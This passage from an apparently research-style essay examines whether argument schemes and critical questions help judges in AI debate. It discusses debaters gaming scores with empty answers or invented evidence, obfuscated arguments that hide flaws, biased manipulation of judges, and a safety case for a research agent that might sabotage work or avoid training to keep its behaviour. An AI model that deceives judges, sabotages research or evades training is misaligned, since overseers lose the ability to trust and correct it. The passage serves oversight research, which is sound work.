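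Adding more AI judges may not help much either, because similar models make similar mistakes. Chang and Chang give a rough formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Five judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.8 are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent judges.

### Counting answered questions

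Chang and Chang's score for critical questions in TRACE has this formula:

scheme fit = accuracy of the scheme labels × (questions answered / questions that apply)

They haven't published any tests of it, so nobody knows whether a higher score goes with a better argument.

A debater could easily raise the score with empty answers. Suppose all six questions about the engineer apply and the scheme label is right. An honest proponent answers four with documents and says she doesn't know whether the engineer has ties to a supplier or whether other engineers agree. If "I don't know" counts as unanswered, her coverage is 4/6, or 67%. A dishonest proponent answers all six with assertions such as "Yes, she is highly credible" and "Yes, her findings rest on solid evidence", and gets 100%.

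Counting only answers that contain a checkable fact would be better, but still wouldn't measure how much each answer matters. The proponent might give five excellent answers about the engineer's career but fail to explain why a bus manufacturer paid the engineer. The proponent would score 83%, even though judges might now have no reason to trust what the engineer says.

Chang and Chang know that debaters can exploit scores and warn against training a system to maximise a single total. They therefore propose hard limits, so that a high score elsewhere can't compensate for, say, too many unsupported premises. But these limits only check what is in the record, so a debater who invents evidence can satisfy all of them.

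Two of their other tests would be useful in any debate because they don't require knowing the right answer. The verdict should stay the same when a designer swaps the speaking order, and it should change when she removes the decisive evidence. In the bus debate, she could remove the log showing that the engineer's test never went below −6 °C. A judge who still gave the challenge full marks would be responding to how the challenge sounded.

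### Using probabilities to weigh an answer

Walton and colleagues asked whether their own method obliges the opponent to accept an argument once the proponent has answered all six questions about an expert. Hahn and Hornikx (2015), in *A normative framework for argument quality*, also ask what happens if there is a relevant seventh question, or if the proponent answers five and nobody raises the sixth.

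Their solution is to keep the schemes and add probabilities. The critical questions show which facts matter, and the probabilities show how much difference those facts make. The method is Bayes' theorem, a standard rule for changing a belief in response to evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

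The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence makes no difference.

Suppose the judge starts out 50% confident that the buses will cope in winter, which is odds of 1 to 1. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the engineer would say they will cope if it is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so once the engineer says this, the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 80%.

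The answers to the critical questions then change the second figure. Each row below starts again from 50%:

| What the judge learns about the engineer | Chance she says so if the buses will cope | Chance she says so if they won't | Likelihood ratio | Probability that they will cope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She is a competent engineer | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Her test never went below −6 °C | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
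| She also has good readings at −15 °C | 80% | 8% | 10 | 91% |
| She would say the same whatever the truth | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% |

In the last row, an undercutter takes the judge back to 50%, where she started. To go below 50%, she would need a rebuttal, such as the council's own records of a borrowed electric bus breaking down in the cold.

This approach also separates two reasons why judges disagree: they may weigh an argument differently, or they may start from different probabilities. Suppose two judges both give the engineer's testimony a likelihood ratio of 4, but one starts at 50% and the other at 20%. The first ends at 80% and the second at 50%, so they reach different verdicts even though they agree about the argument. To measure whether judges score arguments uniformly, a designer should compare their likelihood ratios. If she also wants uniform verdicts, she would have to give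 the judges the same starting probability.

Ratios multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If the engineer's report and Eastbrook's winter record are independent and each have a ratio of 4, together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the engineer relied on Eastbrook's figures, her report adds almost nothing, and the probability should be close to 80%.

*Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* (2022) shows how to put Walton's questions about experts into a Bayesian network, a model that links probabilities so that changing one updates the others. A judge could enter her doubts about the engineer's honesty and have software calculate their effect.

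This method is weak because the judge has to make up most of the numbers. Hahn and Hornikx reply that people may find it much easier to judge a ratio, such as "twice as likely if it's true", than to estimate each probability. Even so, two judges could choose quite different ratios, and a table of exact percentages would make their guesses look like measurements. Using a few broad levels would be more honest. Probabilities also can't determine how much the council should spend on reliable buses, because that depends on what the council values.

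### A score sheet

The sheet below is meant to combine the best parts of these methods, but no one has tested it. The judge completes one sheet for each challenge. The first questions are narrow because checklists seem to help most with narrow questions. The judge also writes a short reason, since the people who rated critical questions for Calvo Figueras and Agerri agreed more once they had to explain each rejection. The sheet does not penalize the proponent for narrowing a claim, but the judge must record the narrower claim and use it from then on.

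The judge rates the strength of the argument as none (a ratio of 1), weak (2), moderate (4) or strong (10), rather than adding up the yes answers.

Before using the sheet, the designer should have two judges complete it separately for trial arguments whose flaws she knows, then compare their entries row by row. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects on each row of a checklist. These rates would show which row needs rewriting, while a single agreement score could hide the problem. About half of the trial arguments should be good. One of Asgari and colleagues' model-written checklists rejected nearly everything, yet it would have been right 89% of the time on a set where 90% of the reports were bad.

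The completed sheet below covers the challenge to the engineer's argument that her figure of 160 km at −15 °C is an extrapolation, and the answer that Eastbrook's buses ran normally at −14 °C.

| Question for the judge | Possible entries | Entry | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the challenge attack? | A premise, the inference or the conclusion | A premise | It questions her evidence for the range |
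| Is the challenge itself correct? | Yes, no or can't tell | Yes | The temperature log confirms it |
| Does the answer address this challenge? | Yes or no | Yes | It is about range in colder weather |
| Does it give a fact that the judge can check? | Yes or no | Yes | Eastbrook published its service figures |
| Does the source support that fact? | Yes, no or can't tell | Yes | 98% of scheduled journeys ran |
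| How much of the challenge does it remove? | All, part or none | Part | The figures don't show how far each bus drove in a day |
| Has the proponent narrowed her claim? | No, or the new claim | No | She still says that all forty buses will cope |
| Does the answer reuse evidence from another argument? | No, or the name of the argument | The Eastbrook analogy | The judge counts this evidence there |
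| How strongly does the engineer's testimony now support the claim? | None, weak, moderate or strong | Weak | Without Eastbrook, it rests on a test in milder weather |

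## Testing typed arguments in AI debate

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have added scheme labels or critical questions to an AI debate and measured whether the judge got more answers right. Three debate experiments from 2026 give some idea of which mistakes typing might fix. Fixed questions could plausibly help judges who repeat a critic's claims without checking them or who overlook a fallacy. They would probably do little about a judge's prior beliefs, and they don't solve the problem of arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. A trial with about 290 cases in each of four groups could detect a ten-point gain in accuracy.

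### The nearest systems

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents CHAL, the closest existing system, which is built for questions without an agreed answer. Each AI debater keeps its position as a graph of labelled parts, such as definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims. A challenger picks from a fixed list of attacks, and another model rules that the challenge succeeds, the defence succeeds or the point is unresolved. However, the labels describe each statement's role, and CHAL does not include Walton's schemes.

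In one test, an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural debated free will ten times under each of three judging standards. The empiricist came out ahead when the judge scored logic alone or logic and ethics together, but lost when the judge scored only ethics, even though the arguments were similar. So the judge's standard can decide the result. These debates can't show whether typed challenges make judges more accurate, because there was no right answer to compare the verdicts with.

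Other systems use schemes without a judged debate. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, a judge model questions one respondent with no opponent. Chang and Chang haven't tested TRACE. The R-Debater system from Li and colleagues uses labels to write speeches.

### Judges who repeat the critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debates in which one model proposes an answer, another agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defends the answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers.

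They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. They also reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer itself.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
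| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those pairings, the critic mostly helped by making judges less likely to endorse wrong answers. A second consultant didn't have the same effect on the programming problems, so the benefit didn't come only from more computation.

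In the last two pairings, the judges often summarised the critic's objection instead of checking it. A typed debate could address this by having the judge record on the score sheet whether the objection is correct. If the critic says that a program fails when the input is zero, the judge would have to work out what the program does with zero.

But this might not have helped the two failing pairings, because their critics were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both problems occurred together, so we can't tell from the experiment whether fixing only one would have helped. A list of questions could prompt a weak critic to look in more places, but it wouldn't give it the skill to recognise a bug.

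Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttal speeches hardly mattered. In the three pairings that benefited, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. This is a reason to avoid long typed exchanges, at least for code, where a judge can often check an objection immediately. But when an argument appeals to an expert, the judge may not be able to assess a question about evidence until the proponent says what the evidence was. A single round of challenges and answers would still be worth trying.

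### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied how 507 people and a range of AI models judged debates about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one debate, judges had to decide whether US policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. About half of the judges started with the wrong general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued opposite sides, each giving three speeches of up to 100 words.

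Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant instead of a debate, it ended at about 50%. The rise is statistically significant, but accuracy would have risen to 50% even if the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people ended up right, which isn't clearly better than chance.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before the debate to 90.4% after, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the larger models started at 85% or higher, which left little room for improvement. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the wrong general belief, it was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved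 from 3.5% to 20.2%. Stronger models now exist, and a judge told to believe something false may answer wrongly simply because it is following instructions.

A fixed set of questions might stop a judge from dismissing an argument just because she dislikes its conclusion, since she would have to say which premise is false or why the inference fails. But she could answer every question fairly and still reach the wrong verdict because she was nearly certain of it from the start. She may also know too little to answer. For example, she can't tell whether a source supports a fact unless she can open the source and understand it.

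In the same study, when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the accuracy of panels with a correct majority fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority tended to give way, whether or not they were right. Human groups did best when Carro and colleagues combined their separate votes and gave confident judges more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges in a typed debate should therefore complete their score sheets alone and then vote, because agreement reached through discussion might only reflect conformity.

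### Judges swayed by presentation

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias:

- Anchoring: repeating early information so that it dominates the judgment.
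- Verbosity: adding length.
- Fallacies: using flawed reasoning, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalisation.
- Jargon: using technical language that adds nothing.

On average, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect.

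Critical questions work best against the fallacies. For a hasty generalisation, the question is whether the example is typical, and for a false causal claim, it is whether something else could explain the effect. Requiring a fact that the judge can check should also help against jargon and padding. Some tricks, such as the straw man, don't fit a scheme. A straw man misrepresents what the opponent said, so the judge has to compare the two speeches.

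Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side after giving their verdict. Those who did were less likely to have chosen that side (48% vs. 63%). Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave explanations. Asking every judge about physical evidence might help, but perhaps better judges were more likely to mention it.

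The study reports a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, that side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories could explain some of the difference. A fixed set of questions wouldn't remove an order effect, because the judge would still hear one side first. The easy solution is to run each debate in both orders.

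Liu and colleagues suggest that judges assess evidence, logic and answers to counterarguments before deciding. They cite research on courts to support using checklists, but didn't test their suggestion in AI debate.

### Obfuscated arguments

All these errors happen when a judge mishandles something that a debater could point out. In the harder obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater makes an argument with a fatal flaw. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither can feasibly find the flaw.

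In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a simple example in which two debaters disagree about whether a huge number has prime factors. The number is the product of two large primes, and the honest debater can run a quick test that proves factors exist without finding them. The dishonest debater replies that there is no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but finding out which would mean solving a factoring problem too hard for either debater.

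If the honest debater picks one range, the dishonest debater can split it in two and make the same claims about the halves. After twenty splits, the judge is looking at about a millionth of the original range and will almost certainly find no factor there.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this trick, but they found more realistic versions when people debated physics problems. The dishonest debater repeatedly chose a relevant sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and had about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is only 1 in 1,024. But neither debater knows which ones are false, and each looks like something an honest debater might say.

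Critical questions about single steps may not solve this problem. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. The opponent can label every step correctly and ask good questions, but the other 999 steps are sound and should pass. A judge who checks twenty steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical, so a judge who rejected every long, complicated argument would also reject many true conclusions.

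A closed list could make matters worse. The honest debater's best evidence about the huge number is the quick test, which is a rebuttal in the narrow sense. If the rules allow only questions about the dishonest debater's steps, the judge never hears about the test. Under open rules, the judge at least hears both arguments, though the dishonest debater can say that the proof behind the test must also contain a hidden error.

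Barnes and Christiano's earlier rules show another weakness of a list that covers only premises. A dishonest debater could make only true claims that together had a misleading implication, and the opponent had to dispute one of them. The researchers therefore added a question to every round about which answer the claims supported. This question lets the opponent make an undercutting challenge.

### Prover-estimator debate

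Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's job. He no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

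Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right, and loses points if she has it wrong. Suppose she makes ten sub-claims and exactly one is false, but neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and one time out of ten she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero:

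0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Under the older rules, Bob would usually have lost because he couldn't point to the false sub-claim. Now Alice gains nothing from hiding the flaw so well that she can't find it either.

But a cautious Bob could also cast doubt on a true claim by giving slightly low estimates for many sub-claims. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

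For a majority vote in which two-thirds of the papers support a claim, ρ is about 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all be true, ρ is 10, so a 1% chance of error in each step could mean a 10% chance that the conclusion fails. A larger ρ also lowers the average reward guaranteed to an honest Alice. In a debate three levels deep, that reward is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10.

Bob may also need about eight times as much computation for each extra sub-claim per level, so Alice has to use only a few at a time. His guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and his best strategy depends on Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

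In the October 2026 successor protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile or picks a sub-claim to dispute. Li and colleagues prove that it works for the same class of problems, but on every question, not just on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

Bob still doesn't need to know where the flaw is, because the rules tell him how likely he should be to pick each sub-claim. But he does need to repeat the debate, about 190 times for a 95% chance of catching the error at the earlier odds of one in 64 for three levels. This is still far less work than checking every branch, which would mean checking 970,299 claims at the bottom level if each claim had 99 sub-claims. For chains of ten necessary steps, however, the chance is one in 1,000 and he would need about 3,000 debates.

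Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, obtaining people's verdicts but using no information about how they reach them. Schemes don't seem to offer a way round this limit. Bob could use them to look first where arguments of a given type usually fail, but a dishonest Alice can read the catalogue too and would put her flaw somewhere else.

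A more promising use of critical questions is to add one about the whole argument, asking how many of its supporting claims would have to be false for the conclusion to fail. If the argument rests on a thousand claims and any one being false would be enough, the judge has reason to doubt the conclusion even when every step she checks is correct.

### The role of obfuscation in a safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that an AI system won't cause serious harm where it is used. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. A developer would train the agent through debate and then have to defend four claims:

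1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It stays mostly honest while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim. If hiding a flaw wins debates, an agent could become excellent at the game by being dishonest. The sketch therefore assumes a protocol that avoids this problem, with prover-estimator debate in mind. The system can be safe even if some arguments are unstable, because the protocol is meant to give no answer in those cases. But the protocol wouldn't be much use if that happened often.

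Typing arguments is more relevant to a different assumption in the sketch, that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. The detective study is evidence that style can interfere with this, and fixed questions might help. They would not help with a third requirement, evidence that the agent isn't avoiding high-scoring strategies during training to keep its behaviour from changing. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch, and better critical questions alone wouldn't change that.

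### A trial with four groups

A trial of typing needs to separate the effect of labels from the effect of having any structure at all. These four groups would do that:

| Group | What the opponent may raise |
| --- | --- |
| Free debate | Anything |
| General list | A premise is false, the inference fails in this case, or the conclusion is false |
| Typed, closed list | Only the critical questions for the argument's scheme |
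| Typed, open list | The scheme's questions, plus everything on the general list |

The most important comparison is between the general list and the typed open list, because they differ only in the labels and their questions. Comparing the two typed groups shows the effect of closing the list. Comparing free debate with the general list shows whether a simple structure alone gives most of the benefit.

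The cases need known answers, but they should also contain the kinds of argument that schemes describe. Programming problems are easy to grade but contain few analogies or appeals to experts. Detective stories suit the trial better, and there should be far more than four of them. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides reasoning with known errors already labelled, which would help count the flaws that each set of rules lets through. The proponent should defend a right answer in about half of the cases.

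All groups should use the same debaters, instructions for judges, sources and word limits, and run each debate in both speaking orders. Dishonest proponents should know the rules of their group and be free to propose misleading labels, because otherwise the closed list would look safer than it is.

A pilot should check that the opponent is better than the unaided judge at spotting wrong answers, since Elasky and colleagues found no benefit when it wasn't. It should also test the labeller and the judge. Ajjour and colleagues found that one of their older models, Mistral-22b, favoured positive or extreme labels in almost every task they examined. A judge with that bias might rate nearly every answer as strong.

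The trial should measure four things:

- Accuracy: how often the judge reaches the right verdict, with wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers counted separately.
- Agreement: Cohen's kappa between two judges who score the same debate alone, and how often both are wrong.
- Decisive flaws barred: the share of known fatal flaws that the rules don't let the opponent raise. The trial should also record flaws that the opponent could have raised but didn't, and flaws that the judge heard about but ignored.
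- Cost: the judge's time and the computation used, including the cost of labelling.

A useful addition would be a separate set of long arguments, each with a hidden flaw that neither debater knows how to find. If typing fails on these but works on ordinary cases, it could still help with everyday arguments.

A fifth group could test the approach in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), in which AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. If it beat typed debate with the same resources, there would be little reason to build a catalogue.

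### How many cases the trial needs

The standard formula for comparing two groups' accuracy, p₁ and p₂, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of cases in each group. The 1.96 is for a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference. The 0.84 is for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 70% to 80%:

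n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

For a rise from 75% to 80%, the formula gives about 1,090. Halving the difference makes the trial almost four times as large:

| Accuracy to compare | Cases per group | Total for four groups | Cases per group with three planned comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 1,160 | 390 |
| 75% and 80% | 1,090 | 4,360 | 1,460 |

The last column divides the 5% risk of a false alarm among the three comparisons described above, so the total risk stays at or below 5%.

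These numbers assume that the verdicts are independent. Showing a few stories to 290 people wouldn't produce 290 independent verdicts, because everyone who reads a misleading story may make the same mistake. If ten people judged each case and the correlation between their errors was 0.2, each group would need about 2.8 times as many verdicts, or roughly 810.

With AI judges, every group can be tested on the same cases. If moving from the general list to the typed open list corrected 15% of the verdicts and turned 5% from right to wrong, about 155 cases would be enough to detect the ten-point gain.

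Differences in agreement are harder to detect. If two judges agreed on 85% of verdicts and kappa was 0.7, the margin of error for kappa in a group of 290 cases would be about 0.08. The kappas of two groups of that size would have to differ by about 0.12 for the difference to be clear.

Even if a trial succeeds, judges could still be too unreliable for important decisions, since a judge who is 80% accurate is wrong one time in five. A useful follow-up would repeat the best version with well-trained judges who have plenty of time, to see how accurate they can get.

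### Which results would count for typing

The best result for typing would be higher accuracy in the typed open group than in the general group, for a reasonable amount of extra work. It would be especially convincing if opponents also found more exceptions and unreliable sources, the flaws that scheme questions are supposed to bring to mind. Equal accuracy could also count in favour of typing if judges agreed more or took much less time, provided they didn't also make more of the same mistakes.

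A closed list would need stronger evidence. It should be about as accurate as the open list, use fewer resources, and keep very few decisive flaws out of the debate, even when dishonest proponents choose labels to hide them. A closed list that kept out 18% of those flaws, as in the earlier invented example, would be hard to defend unless judges ignored even more of them under the open rules.

If the general list did as well as the typed open list on accuracy, agreement and cost, a designer should drop the labels and keep the three general challenges. If free debate also did as well, even those challenges would be unnecessary. If typing raised agreement but lowered accuracy, that would be clear evidence against it, because the questions would be leading judges to the same wrong answers.

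A trial with 290 cases per group could easily miss a five-point gain, so a non-significant result alone wouldn't rule one out. The confidence interval would show how large a benefit was still possible. If it ran from −2 to +12 points, a larger trial would be worthwhile, but an interval from −6 to +1 would be a good reason to stop.
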